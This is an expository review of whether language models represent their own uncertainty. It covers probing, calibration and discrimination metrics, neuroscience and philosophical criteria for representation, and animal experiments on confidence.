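# Correlational and causal evidence that language models represent their own uncertainty

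## What does it mean for a language model to be uncertain?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. These models answer many questions correctly and some wrongly, often in the same confident tone. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that distinguish right answers from wrong ones, both in what the models write and in the numbers they compute while writing it. They have found many such signals, but determining whether any of them amounts to the model's own uncertainty is a separate and harder problem.

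*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. The researchers asked Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model, which UK city was the first European City of Culture, in 1990. The answer is Glasgow. The model settled on York, wrote that it was not 100% sure, and put its confidence at 85%. The researchers had also trained a probe, a simple statistical model that estimates the probability that the answer is right from the network's activations (the internal numbers it computes while running). The probe gave York a 66.5% chance of being right, so it also rated the wrong answer as more likely right than wrong. One question cannot show which number is the better guide, but on 1,000 other trivia questions, the model's stated confidence missed the actual rate of correct answers by about 18 percentage points on average, while the probe missed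 it by less than 2.

Which of these numbers is the model's uncertainty, if either is? The model produced the 85% itself, but perhaps only because a high number is what usually follows in sentences of that kind. The 66.5% comes from the better guide, but the researchers computed it and the model never received it. There is a further candidate, since the model also gave some probability to other cities at the moment it wrote "York". Someone who calls a model uncertain may mean any of these things:

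- The model's output distribution is spread out, so that several different answers each get a sizeable share of the probability.
- An experimenter can predict the model's errors from its activations.
- The model itself carries an estimate of how likely it is to be right, and acts on it, for instance by stating a lower number or declining to answer.

The last claim is the one in dispute, and evidence for the other two does not settle it.

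A model's output can be spread out even when the model has no view on the question. An untrained network gives nearly every token about the same probability, so its output is about as spread out as it could be, yet it has no view on European Cities of Culture. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) formally distinguish a model's credence in an answer from the frequency with which the model generates that answer. The randomness in the frequency comes from the sampling procedure, so the two coincide only under an extra assumption, which most work based on resampling makes tacitly. When they measured confidence by resampling, one Qwen model was more confident about a two-step question than about its second step alone in 31% of cases, although getting the whole question right requires getting that step right. Either the model's beliefs are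 incoherent or its sampling frequencies do not reflect them.

Predicting errors from a model's activations also doesn't show that the model represents its own uncertainty, because activations can contain other information that correlates with errors. A mechanic can hear that an engine is about to fail, even though the engine contains no estimate of its own failure. A low-oil sensor wired to cut the ignition would be different, because the engine itself would use the signal. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, trained probes to spot wrong answers to questions about company filings, and as a control trained the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of the model. Given one right and one wrong answer, the control probe ranked them correctly 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The untrained copy had no estimate of whether its answers were right, so the probe was using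 surface features of the text that correlate with errors. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that a probe can also succeed merely by recognising hard questions.

Even a very accurate probe may track something other than whether the model will answer wrongly. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted mistakes in the early steps of arithmetic problems. Their probe distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones almost perfectly, but did little better than chance at predicting which corrupted problems the model would get wrong. It was detecting the mistakes in the input rather than how likely the model was to answer wrongly.

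We must also show that the model uses its representation of uncertainty. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, where they note that experimenters can extract confidence signals from models, but that whether models use those signals to control their behavior is a separate question. Use is also one of the four tests that neuroscientists apply to candidate representations in the brain.

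### Uncertainty and confidence

Uncertainty is how far a system's information leaves a question open. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, explain why it is awkward to study. Most of what a brain represents, such as the steepness of a slope, is a feature of the world that an experimenter can measure directly. A hiker's uncertainty about the slope is a property of the hiker's beliefs, and two hikers looking at the same slope may have different amounts of it. Where beliefs take the form of a probability distribution, a common summary is the entropy,

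H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which is zero when one possibility has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

Confidence is narrower than uncertainty. It is an estimate of the probability that one chosen answer is correct. Suppose one model splits its probability evenly between York and Glasgow, while another gives York 50% and ten other cities 5% each. Both have 50% confidence in York, but the entropy is 1 bit in the first case and about 2.7 bits in the second. In most experiments on language models, the uncertainty is only about whether the given answer is correct, so confidence determines uncertainty. Uncertainty is highest at 50% confidence and falls on either side, so 3% confidence in an answer is near-certainty that it is wrong.

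The source of the uncertainty also matters. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and would shrink if the model knew more, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the question and would remain. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the example of a fair coin, where no amount of training data lets a model do better than 50% on heads. Ambiguity can also spread out a model's output. London hosted the Olympics in 1908, 1948 and 2012, so a model that knows all three dates may well vary its answer from one run to the next when asked for the year. In the terms of *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), such a model is epistemically confident even though its output is spread out.

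Researchers mostly avoid this problem by using trivia questions with one short answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly assumes that any remaining ambiguity in these datasets is negligible. That assumption is probably tolerable for well-edited trivia.

### Measuring confidence from outside

Log-probability confidence is one of three usual ways to put a number on a model's confidence without examining its internals. The experimenter computes it from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. In a multiple-choice test, this can be the probability of a single answer token, such as "2"; for longer answers, it is often the average log-probability per token. In one variant, the experimenter shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and computes P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

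A second approach is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree in meaning, so that "1961" and "August 4, 1961" count as a match. This takes eight or sixteen runs, while the other approaches take one or two. It also misses errors that the model makes every time. On one of Wang's two sets of financial questions, when all eight resamples agreed, the answer was wrong 15 to 23% of the time, depending on the model.

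Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states when asked, as a number or a phrase. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) used a typical prompt, which requests a best guess and a score from 0 to 100%, and found that models from several families gave high scores to wrong answers. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) instead asked for the number in a separate step after the model had answered, which makes it easier to study the rating as its own computation.

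Some recent frontier models have been overconfident on tests and others underconfident. On a chart-reading quiz in Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro stated average confidences of 97.9 and 97.8, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro 84.3%. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

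The measures also do not reliably agree with one another. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a score for how well the certainty of a model's wording matches the agreement among its sampled answers. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.5 means the wording is independent of the agreement. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

### Calibration and discrimination

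A confidence measure can be good in two ways. It is well calibrated if it agrees with the actual rate of correct answers, so that about 80% of the answers given at 80% are right. It discriminates well if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half of them at 90% confidence and half at 60%:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
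|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |

To get the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the share of bets one would win by always betting that the correct answer has the higher confidence. Here, 65 correct and 35 wrong answers make 2,275 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 35 × 20 = 700 pairs, and the two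 tie in 35 × 15 + 30 × 20 = 1,125. The AUROC is therefore (700 + 562.5) / 2,275, or about 0.55, only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Relabelling every 90% as 70% and leaving the 60% alone reduces the calibration error to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.55 because the answers keep the same ranking. The standard correction, temperature scaling, is less flexible. It divides all the model's raw scores for its options (its logits) by a constant T before they are converted to probabilities, with T chosen on separate data to make the calibration error small. If each answer in the example is a choice between two options, a T of about 2.6 lowers 90% to 70% but also lowers 60% to 54%, leaving an error of about 0.03.

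Real data behave much the same way. Xi and colleagues rescaled Qwen3-14B's stated confidence with a flexible order-preserving curve, and its calibration error on trivia fell from 0.178 to 0.013 while the AUROC stayed at 0.825. On three other question sets the same curve left an average error of 0.274, so the repair did not travel well. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), temperature scaling cut the error of GPT-4.1's log-probability confidence from 0.442 to 0.157 and moved the AUROC only from 0.644 to 0.623. (With more than two options, a change of temperature can reorder a few answers to different questions, so the AUROC need not stay exactly put.)

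A model can also be well calibrated without discriminating between its right and wrong answers. Matta and colleagues point out that a model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports the reverse for a frontier model that estimated its chances of settling open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 62% and it solved 9 of 87, so it was very poorly calibrated, but its AUROC was 0.714. That AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes, but the ranking would still have helped someone decide which conjectures to try first.

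How the measures rank depends on the model and the questions. Matta and colleagues tested a Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 hard factual questions and got an AUROC of 0.825 from agreement across samples, but at most 0.60 from verbal confidence or the true/false variant. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly equal AUROCs for Gemma 3 27B on trivia, 0.74 from verbal confidence and 0.76 from log-probability confidence, though verbal confidence was better calibrated.

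Both scores only compare numbers with outcomes, so they would be the same whether the numbers came from the model, a probe, or a human expert judging the model's answers. To learn whether the model itself has such a number and uses it, we have to examine its internals.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of the text as a vector, a list of numbers (5,120 in Qwen3-14B), and updates these vectors in a series of layers (40 in that model). Each layer reads the vector at every position and adds something to it. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into logits, and these into probabilities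 for the next token.

Information flows only forward through the text, so the model's state at the token just after an answer can depend on the question and the answer, but not on a later request to rate them.

A direction is a fixed vector w in this space along which some property seems to vary. If h is the residual stream at some position, the product w·h is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. The main methods build on this picture:

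- Probing means training a simple model, often a logistic regression on w·h, to predict a property such as correctness from the activations.
- Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes.
- Patching means replacing activations in one run with those recorded in another, for example a run on the same question with a different answer filled in.
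- Ablation means removing a signal, often by replacing it with its average value over many inputs.

Steering, patching and ablation can test whether the model uses a signal because, unlike probes, they change the model's computation. Each of the three methods supports a somewhat different conclusion.

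## What would show that an internal state represents uncertainty?

Neither a successful probe nor a successful steering experiment is enough to show that a state represents uncertainty. Neuroscientists face the same problem, because a brain area can respond to something without representing it. They have worked out in some detail what evidence would show that an area does represent something.

### Four tests from neuroscience

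Walker and colleagues apply four tests to claims that some brain activity represents uncertainty. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) states the tests formally. In its running example, a person looks at an apple and decides whether to eat it while researchers record brain activity. Here s is the feature of interest, the apple's ripeness; r is the neural response; n is any other feature, such as colour; and b is the person's behaviour. For a language model, s might be whether the model lacks the answer to a question, r its activations at some position, n the length of the question, and b the confidence it states.

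In the formulas, the entropy H measures how much something varies across the trials of an experiment. H(s|r) is the entropy of s that remains, on average, for someone who knows r. The mutual information I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r) is how much knowing r reduces the entropy of s on average, which equals how much knowing s reduces the entropy of r.

- Sensitivity is I(s;r) / H(s), the share of the variation in s that r accounts for. At 1, one can infer s from r without error.
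- Specificity is I(s;r) / H(r), the share of the variation in r that s accounts for. It is low if r mostly responds to other things.
- Invariance is 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s). The term I(n;r|s) is what n tells us about r when we already know s. If ripe apples produce the same response whether they are red or green, and so do unripe ones, invariance to colour is 1.
- Functionality means that later processing gets its information about s from r. It has no formula of this kind, because use is a causal matter and the other three quantities are statistical.

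The first three range from 0 to 1, and real representations fall short of 1. People who know little about trees often mistake other trees for beeches, but they still represent those trees as beeches.

The word "specificity" has changed its meaning between the two papers. In the 2023 paper it is a test that controls for a confound: does r still track s when n stays fixed? The 2026 paper calls this conditional sensitivity, I(s;r|n) / H(s|n), or conditional specificity, I(s;r|n) / H(r|n), depending on the divisor. Below, "specificity" has its 2026 meaning. (Neither paper means the true-positive and true-negative rates that go by the same names in medical testing.)

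High sensitivity is easy to get. Processing can preserve or lose information about an input but cannot add any, so the retina contains everything in an image that the rest of the visual system uses to recognise a cat. Similarly, a language model's first layer contains the words of the question, and a powerful enough probe could estimate from them how hard the question is. This is one reason to prefer simple probes, which detect only information that a later stage could easily extract. But Pohl and colleagues point out that a decoder's performance gives only a lower bound on sensitivity, so a failed probe does not show that the information is absent. And even if one probe decodes uncertainty more easily than another decodes question length, the activations may still be more sensitive to length.

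### Why uncertainty is a hard target

Researchers can cut an apple open to check whether it is ripe, but they can't directly observe how uncertain a person is about its ripeness, so they rely on proxies. Walker and colleagues divide these into proxies based on the input, such as the amount of noise in an image, and proxies based on behaviour, such as confidence ratings, response times or refusals to bet. Both kinds can be inaccurate, because a person may not notice the noise, and ratings depend on how well people can introspect.

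Studies of language models usually use wrong answers as a proxy for uncertainty. This proxy is rough for any single question, since a model can be confident and wrong or guess correctly. Suppose a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in 50 answers and 90% confidence in another 50, and gets 30 of the first group and 45 of the second right. A probe that read this confidence perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.70 for predicting errors. A probe that reached 0.85 on the same answers would have to be using information that the model's confidence leaves out. A probe that predicts errors better therefore does not always measure the model's uncertainty more accurately.

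Neuroscientists use their proxies in two ways. In the correlational approach, they look for brain activity that goes up and down with the proxy, and assume little about how the brain encodes anything. Walker and colleagues give the example of a brain-imaging study by Vilares and others, who showed people a cloud of dots and asked them to locate its centre. The centre was harder to judge when the dots were widely scattered than when they were close together. The researchers searched the whole brain for areas whose activity tracked the scatter, and found some in the early visual cortex. However, those areas may respond to the scatter itself, whether or not the person is uncertain.

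The code-driven approach starts instead from how the brain encodes the possibilities. Geurts and colleagues showed people faint striped patterns and asked them to report the angle of the stripes and how sure they were. They modelled p(r|s), the probability of activity pattern r in the visual cortex given angle s. Bayes' rule then gives p(s|r), the probability of each angle given the activity on a particular trial. They used the standard deviation of this distribution as a measure of uncertainty, since it is larger when the activity fits a wider range of angles. They computed this measure without using people's ratings of how sure they were, and it correlated with those ratings.

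A probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones is a correlational tool. Log-probability confidence is closer to the code-driven approach, because it starts from the probabilities the model gives to possible continuations. The model's last layer defines the code, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess it, but the code is for tokens. Walker and colleagues warn that if the activity represents a feature other than the one the experimenter assumed, the decoded uncertainty will be about that other feature. A model that splits its probability between "1961" and "August" may be uncertain only about how to phrase a date. The code-driven approach also finds uncertainty only where the possibilities are represented. If a model computed its confidence as a separate quantity elsewhere, only a correlational search would find it.

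### A detector of obscurity

An internal state can correlate with a model's errors without representing its uncertainty. Suppose a model cannot correctly answer 40 of 50 questions about obscure people and 10 of 50 questions about famous people. Suppose also that one of its internal states switches on whenever the person is obscure. If we used this state to predict which questions the model cannot answer, we would be right about 40 obscure questions and 40 famous ones, which is 80% accuracy.

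The state is on for all 50 questions about obscure people, including the 10 the model can answer, and off for all 50 about famous people, including the 10 it cannot. Within either group, the state does not distinguish the answers the model knows from those it doesn't. By contrast, consider a state that responds to ignorance but is wrong 20% of the time in both groups. Among the obscure people, it is on for 32 of the 40 unknown answers and 2 of the 10 known ones. Among the famous people, it is on for 8 of the 10 unknown answers and 8 of the 40 known ones.

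| | Obscurity detector | Ignorance detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting ignorance | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity to ignorance | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Specificity to ignorance | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Conditional sensitivity, with fame fixed | 0 | 0.25 |
| Invariance to fame | 0 | 1 |

(The model is ignorant on half of all the questions, so H(s) is 1 bit. Either detector leaves 0.72 bits of it, and so supplies 0.28.)

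We can't distinguish a state that represents uncertainty about a person from one that represents the person's fame until we hold fame fixed. Pohl and colleagues make the same point with a species of apple whose red fruit tends to be ripe and whose green fruit tends not to be. An experimenter who uses only these apples may mistake a response to colour for a response to ripeness, and should also use apples that stay green when ripe. The equivalent here is to add to the dataset famous people about whom the model has little information and obscure people about whom it has a lot.

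Researchers can also control for confounds in the probe itself. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt et al., 2021) measures how much a model's activations reveal about a property beyond what a baseline reveals. With word identity as the baseline, the paper finds that properties such as part of speech remain accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested. For confidence, the baseline could be the fame of the person asked about, the length of the question and its topic. The method controls only for confounds that researchers have measured.

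Obscurity is a good reason for doubt. People also hesitate over a name they have barely heard, and we don't conclude that they lack a sense of uncertainty. But a state that detects obscurity doesn't thereby represent uncertainty. If a model combines obscurity with other evidence, such as how readily an answer came up, the state that holds the combined result is the candidate for representing uncertainty.

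### Why observation cannot establish use

Suppose that we have found a state r that passes all the statistical tests, and that r also predicts the confidence the model states. It is tempting to conclude that the model consults r when it states its confidence. But at least two arrangements would produce the same data:

```
Use:            question → r → stated confidence

Common cause:   r ← question → q → stated confidence
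```

In the common-cause arrangement, q is another state that nobody has examined. A hard question changes both r and q, but only q affects the confidence the model states. Even so, r and the stated confidence would rise and fall together. Pohl and colleagues describe a neural version, in which activity spills over into a neighbouring brain area that carries information about both the stimulus and the behaviour but plays no part in the decision.

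Neuroscientists can narrow the options by showing the same stimulus many times and checking whether the variation in r, which comes from neural noise, predicts behaviour. A correlation still wouldn't prove that the brain uses r, because r may share its noise with q. This partial test is mostly unavailable in a transformer, because the same text produces the same activations, apart from tiny numerical differences. The activations vary meaningfully only if the model first writes something different.

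An experimenter can record every activation in a language model, including q. This helps in finding q, but the recording only shows the values that occurred. To learn whether r affects the stated confidence, we must know what that confidence would have been with a different r and everything else upstream unchanged. We could calculate this from the model's weights, but the calculation would itself be an intervention on r.

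An intervention sets r directly, so that the question no longer determines it. If the stated confidence then changes, r causally influences it. In a classic example from research on motion perception, Salzman and colleagues stimulated monkeys' neurons that respond to a particular direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction.

An intervention can show that a model uses r, but not what r represents. For example, a model might decline to answer whenever the obscurity detector is on. If switching the detector off stops the model from declining, and switching it on during a question about a famous person makes the model decline to answer something it knows, we have shown that the model uses the detector. The detector still represents obscurity, however. A state that represented politeness, or a preference for short answers, could also alter the confidence a model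 states. The statistical tests and the intervention therefore have to be about the same state. It is not enough for one direction to predict errors well and another to change the model's behaviour.

### Source invariance and probabilistic transfer

A confound can be hard to hold fixed. In one monkey experiment, Walker and colleagues compared only trials on which the image had the same contrast. Activity in the visual cortex still predicted how uncertainly the monkey would act, which suggests that the activity represents uncertainty rather than contrast. *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues, 2024) questions this interpretation, because the monkey's estimate of the contrast will vary from trial to trial even when the contrast does not. The neurons may represent this estimate, and some later area may turn it into uncertainty.

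The same problem arises with fame. A researcher might match people by visits to their encyclopedia pages, but the model is presumably affected by how often each name appeared in its training data, which can differ a good deal between people with equal page visits. A state that tracked the familiarity of a name would then pass the control for fame.

Lippl and colleagues propose varying the source of the uncertainty. Rain and darkness, for example, both make it harder to judge the speed of an approaching car. If a state is the same on a rainy afternoon and a dry night whenever the speed is equally uncertain, it is hard to see what it could represent except uncertainty. They call this property source invariance. They also require feature specificity, meaning that the state represents uncertainty about one feature, such as the car's speed, separately from uncertainty about another, such as its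 distance. Without this second requirement, the state might reflect only a general effect of being in a difficult situation.

We can test for source invariance by training a decoder on one source of uncertainty and testing it on another. For a language model, we could train a probe on mistakes about obscure people and then apply it to long multiplications. If the probe gives high readings for the problems the model gets wrong and low readings for those it gets right, the state is probably not about people. If it gives every problem the same reading, it detects obscurity rather than uncertainty. Source invariance comes in degrees, and no particular number of sources is enough, though a varied set is more convincing than a uniform one.

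A model might fail this test and still track its uncertainty, using one signal for facts and another for arithmetic. The claim should then be limited to a certain state representing uncertainty about factual recall. Separate signals would also be less useful to the model, because it would have to learn to decline when each one is high, rather than learning this once for a shared signal.

Source invariance would show that a state represents uncertainty, but not that it works as a probability. For example, a driver might estimate a car's speed by taking a weighted average of a measurement and the usual speed on that road, giving the measurement a weight of 1/(1 + a), where a is larger in worse conditions. This might be a rule of thumb, but it is also exactly what Bayes' rule prescribes if speeds are normally distributed with variance 1 and measurement errors are normally distributed with variance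 a. Lippl and colleagues argue that almost any behaviour on a single task will look like probabilistic reasoning under some set of assumptions.

They therefore propose using a second task to test for what they call probabilistic transfer. Researchers infer from the first task what probabilities the subject must have, if it has any, and use these to predict how it will behave on the second task at levels of uncertainty it has not yet met there. The subject passes if it behaves as predicted. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in an answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, answering gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If a wrong answer loses three points, answering loses 0.2 points on average. A model that has a probability can work out from the new penalty that it should now decline, whereas one that has only learned to decline when some signal passes a certain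 level would need feedback to find a new level. People seem to do something similar to probabilistic transfer. In an experiment by Whiteley and Sahani, they chose nearly optimally between options with unequal rewards without immediate feedback.

Transfer is a demanding standard, and a state that fails it can still represent uncertainty in some rougher way. But if we want to treat the percentages given as verbal confidence as probabilities, it is reasonable to require transfer.

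### Philosophical standards for language models

Philosophers have proposed standards specifically for language models. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use this information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

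The information and use conditions correspond to sensitivity and functionality, while the misrepresentation condition is an addition. A representation can be mistaken, but smoke, which carries information about fire, is not mistaken when it comes from a theatre's smoke machine. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Representing therefore cannot be just carrying information, because then nothing could represent falsely.

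*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this proposal's conditions are relative to a task, so that the same activations may count as a representation in one task but not in another, which makes the attributions less general and less useful for explanation. It also drops the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider the condition redundant for their purposes, since anything that can mark a claim as true can also mark a false claim as true. For confidence, though, the condition suggests a useful experiment, in which one patches a high-confidence state into a run where the model is about to answer incorrectly. If the model then treats the answer as reliable, the state has caused an error in the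 same way that a false belief would.

Herrmann and Levinstein give four conditions for a state to be belief-like, all of them matters of degree. The state should be accurate on subjects where we expect the model to know the truth, because true beliefs are supposed to explain its success. It should be coherent, so that rephrasing a sentence doesn't change the belief and degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. It should be uniform, so that one method of decoding works for cities, numbers and every other subject. Finally, the model should use the state to decide what to output.

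Herrmann and Levinstein use their own earlier work to explain why accuracy is not enough. Other researchers had trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, with good results on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even after some training on negated sentences. The probes had learned something that coincides with truth only in sentences without negation. Coherence is not enough either, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" would be about as coherent as one that tracks "this is true".

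For confidence, coherence requires that a model's confidence that York is the right answer and its confidence that York is the wrong answer add up to 100%. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a finding by Freedman and Toni that the credences models report violate basic axioms of probability. Using resampling, Matta and colleagues found a model more confident of a whole question than of one of its parts, which is also incoherent. Herrmann and Levinstein would answer that people are incoherent too, and that talking about their beliefs is still very useful. That seems fair for small violations. The incoherence may also come from the measurement, and a state inside the model may be more coherent than the numbers the model reports.

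Uniformity is the most debatable of the four. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves call it pragmatic, because a scattered representation would be little use to anyone trying to read it. But it's not obvious why whether a model has a belief should depend on whether we can conveniently decode it. They also cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction for truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities. Source invariance is a better-motivated requirement for a representation of confidence, since it also helps settle what the state represents.

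Herrmann and Levinstein answer sceptics who reject the search for such representations because a language model only predicts the next word. They argue that this objection confuses what training rewards with how the system achieves it. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, and one result was creatures that keep track of the truth, at least about some things. Keeping track of what is true, or of what it knows, may likewise help a system predict text.

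### Do models literally have credences?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that when researchers write that a model is "85% confident", they generally mean it literally rather than as shorthand. Researchers want honest models, and they recognise that a model could be well calibrated merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. This distinction between honesty and calibration makes sense only if the model has a credence, or degree of belief, that the stated number can match or fail to match. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if models do have credences, the usual measurements may not track them.

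Each of the three usual measurements has its own difficulty:

- A stated confidence is one random draw from several numbers that the model might have produced.
- Agreement among samples depends on settings that the user chooses. One common setting restricts sampling to the likeliest tokens, and a strict enough restriction would make almost any model agree with itself.
- Output probabilities belong to tokens, whereas credences belong to propositions.

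They examine several ways to derive a model's confidence in a proposition from its token probabilities. We could ask whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and take the probability of "Yes", but the model could also agree by saying "sure" or "absolutely". We could add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing and divide by the total for agreeing and disagreeing, which is in effect the true/false variant of log-probability confidence. But this leaves out "probably" and "perhaps", which also express a degree of belief. If a model gives 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably", there is no obvious way to combine these into one number. The probabilities also change when we reword the question.

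These arguments work against anyone who equates a model's credence with one of its outputs, but they are less damaging if we treat an output as a measurement that may contain error. We can avoid the randomness of sampling by reading the model's whole distribution over possible ratings, and we can average over several wordings. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a belief as a hidden variable that each output measures with some error, and tests whether the belief predicts what a model will do in decision problems. For highly capable models it does, and the probabilities these models state are relatively good measurements of it. This answers much of Keeling and Street's worry about measurement, at least for such problems, but it does not identify which state inside the model drives the decisions.

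Keeling and Street point out that a probe could predict which sentences are true by reading a model's desires, if the model happened to want true things to be the case. More realistically, an internal state that looks like low confidence might be caution, which would also correlate with errors and make the model decline to answer. To separate the two, we could strengthen or weaken the state while offering the model one bet that its answer is right and another that it is wrong. Strengthening the state should make the model bet that it is wrong if the state represents low confidence, but refuse both bets if it represents caution. Researchers who study animals already infer confidence from wagers and from how long an animal will wait for a reward, because animals cannot report their confidence in words.

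## What has neuroscience learned by disturbing confidence signals?

Researchers have recorded brain activity in animals during wagering and waiting tasks and found that some of it rises and falls with confidence. They then silenced or stimulated some of the areas involved to learn whether the animals use that activity.

### Measuring confidence without words

Kepecs and colleagues (2008) had rats smell a mixture of two odours and go left or right depending on which was stronger. During the task, they recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps to predict rewards. As Yeung and Summerfield recount in *Metacognition in human decision-making* (2012), neurons there fired at different rates after right and wrong choices, before the rats learned the outcome and even when the mixtures were equally difficult.

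Kiani and Shadlen (2009) had monkeys judge the overall direction of a cloud of moving dots. The percentage of dots that moved together, called the coherence, set the difficulty. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets, and a correct answer earned a large reward. On some trials, a third target offered a smaller but certain reward. The monkeys chose this sure bet more often when the motion was weak. When they turned it down, they were more accurate than on trials where it was not available. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, point out that this improvement holds even for exact replays of the same dots, so the monkeys were not just avoiding displays that looked hard.

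The recordings came from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which helps direct gaze. While a monkey watches the dots, LIP neurons for the target it is about to choose fire faster and faster, and those for the other target fire more slowly. On sure-bet trials, the firing rate ended up about halfway between these two rates.

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, trained a logistic regression to predict whether a choice was right from the activity of LIP neurons during a 0.1-second window shortly before the monkey moved its eyes. Its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.57 for a decoder that used only gaze position. The neurons' average firing rate before a choice is much the same whatever the difficulty, so the information lies in the differences among them. Some fire more when the motion is strong, and others when the decision has taken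 a long time. This decoder is the same kind of tool as a linear probe on a language model, with the same limitation. The monkeys had no way to report their confidence, so the recordings cannot show that the monkeys used the information.

Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) explain in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* that the sure bet also has a drawback. On each trial the animal either answers or opts out, so the experimenter never sees both a choice and the confidence in it. A monkey might also opt out because its attention has lapsed. Lak and colleagues therefore measured how long rats would wait for a reward. After smelling the odours and choosing a side, a rat had to keep its snout in place for a random delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds. A rat that chose wrongly got no water and no signal that it was wrong, so it eventually gave up and started a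 new trial. On 10 to 15% of correct trials, the experimenters withheld the water to see how long the rat would stay.

The best waiting time follows from Bayes' rule. Let C be the rat's confidence, and suppose that after a correct choice the water arrives with an exponentially distributed delay of mean τ (1.5 seconds in the experiment, ignoring the fixed half-second at the start). The longer the rat waits in vain, the more likely it is that it chose wrongly. After t seconds, it can expect water at the rate

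r(t) = (1/τ) × C e^(−t/τ) / (1 − C + C e^(−t/τ)).

It should leave when this rate falls below κ, the average rate of reward it would earn by starting again. Solving for t gives

t* = τ ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − κτ)/(κτ) ].

The best waiting time therefore rises with the log odds of being right. If new trials bring one reward every 15 seconds, κτ is 0.1, and the rat should wait 3.9 seconds at 60% confidence and 6.6 seconds at 90%. The ten rats behaved much as this model predicts. Their accuracy was near chance on the trials where they gave up soonest and nearly perfect on those where they waited longest.

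### When confidence changes and accuracy does not

Lak and colleagues then silenced the orbitofrontal cortex of four rats with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing. The rats chose the correct side as often as before, and the group's average wait did not change. But compared with control days, they waited less after correct choices and longer after wrong ones. Waiting time distinguished correct from wrong choices less well in all four rats, as measured by AUROC.

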